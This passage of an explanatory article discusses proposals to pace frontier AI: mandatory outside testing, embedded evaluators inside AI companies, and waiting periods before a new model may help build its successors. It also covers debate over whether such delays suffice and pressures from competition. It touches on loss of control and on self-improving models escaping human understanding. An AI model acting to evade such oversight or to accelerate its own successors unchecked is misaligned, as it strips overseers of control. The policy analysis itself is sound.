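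In November, he added proposals for American law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training a powerful model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. The law would also require embedded evaluators, minimum safety standards for further progress, and a delay before a new model could help build more advanced ones.

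This goes further than Anthropic's earlier support for state laws that mainly require companies to disclose information. The Decoder reports that Amodei had already called in 2026 for mandatory outside tests covering automated research, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. He compared the tests to the inspections aircraft must pass before they can fly.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators would have much the same access as employees. They would check whether a company follows its safety rules, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators in September and has begun working with them.

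Any agreement to slow down requires rivals to trust one another, a problem that evaluators could solve. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators could check a company's practices against its claims. If a company promised not to use a new model for research for two months, for example, an evaluator with access to its records could look for violations.

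Evaluators would find it harder to judge the research itself, because they would face as much work as the company's staff and would usually know less about it. An agent's record might show that it followed the rules even if its conclusions about the next model were wrong. Evaluators are therefore more useful for checking that people did a review than for making up for its weaknesses.

The evaluators' independence also matters. Anthropic invited its evaluators voluntarily, and a company that grants access can usually withdraw it. A legal requirement to grant access would make withdrawing it harder, and would also cover companies that don't want to invite anyone.

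### A waiting period for new models

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write code and filter data. In the most extreme form, each model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, which Amodei thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

He proposes a waiting period to limit this process. A model significantly more capable than earlier ones couldn't help improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Eli Lifland and co-authors have also proposed a required delay before a new model may do AI research.

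Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time.

A fixed delay matters little while models take months to develop and a great deal if they take weeks. If each model takes *d* days to develop and the next can't begin until the waiting period of *w* days is over, then:

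models per year = 365 / (*d* + *w*)

| Days to develop each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

At today's pace, Anthropic's 14-day wait would hardly slow progress. But if AI could develop a new model in a week, the same wait would cut the number of models per year by two-thirds. With a 90-day wait, a company could produce at most about four generations a year, however fast its agents worked.

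The real effect would be smaller than the table shows, because the company's previous model could keep doing research during the wait. A company could also avoid the rule by improving a model in small steps, none of which counted as a significant advance. OpenBrain in *AI 2027* updates Agent-2 every day, and it isn't clear when a waiting period for such a model would begin.

The rule also depends on a distinction between capabilities and alignment research. Anthropic's promise covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so the new model could work on alignment straight away. But Pachocki says the two kinds of research have been closely linked. An agent that finds a better way to make models follow instructions may also make them more useful, and somebody would have to decide whether the rule allows that work.

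People would also have to use the time well. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers could produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Two weeks wouldn't be enough to review the work behind a new model, but it might be enough to run safety tests on the model and study a sample of its behaviour. That would still be useful if the company were willing to extend the wait when the results looked bad.

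### Whether the delay is long enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Häggström assumes six generations, which he suspects is too optimistic. He also assumes that research makes no progress during each wait. On these assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, so the law Amodei proposes could come close to his goal of gaining a year or two, while Anthropic's present rule would fall far short.

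Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its competitors do, a position known as SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, has argued against SURA, and the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have criticised his argument.

### The objection from competition

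The main argument against stopping alone is that others would continue. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also thinks people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

How much a delay matters to a company depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival, as OpenBrain is when its committee votes. If each wait delayed the company by the full amount and the rival never waited, a 60-day wait would use up the lead on the first model, and 14-day waits would use it up after about four. A company might therefore accept a short delay and refuse a longer one, though this doesn't show that continuing would be safe.

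A company that stops can also lose its influence over the industry, because its customers and researchers could go to a rival that takes fewer precautions. But a halt by a leading company might persuade governments that the danger is real, as Häggström's side hopes. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid much of the problem by slowing down together. Both companies' leaders say they want the industry to slow, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has publicly agreed with Dario Amodei of Anthropic that it needs to control the pace of frontier AI development. Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with these two. If so, an agreement between them might gain some time even if China didn't join, but only for as long as they kept their joint lead. Competition law could also be an obstacle.

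Governments have been less willing to support a slowdown. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected one and that China called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wants to combine cooperation on safety with limits on China's access to advanced chips. He thinks these limits make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they also give China a reason to see the proposal as an attempt to hold it back. The two governments have agreed on at least one smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

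US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than a delay and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. With a ban, lawmakers would not have to decide how long to wait, but they would have to define which systems are too powerful for people to control, clearly enough for developers to recognise such a system before building it. Field's interviewees saw the same problem in red lines.
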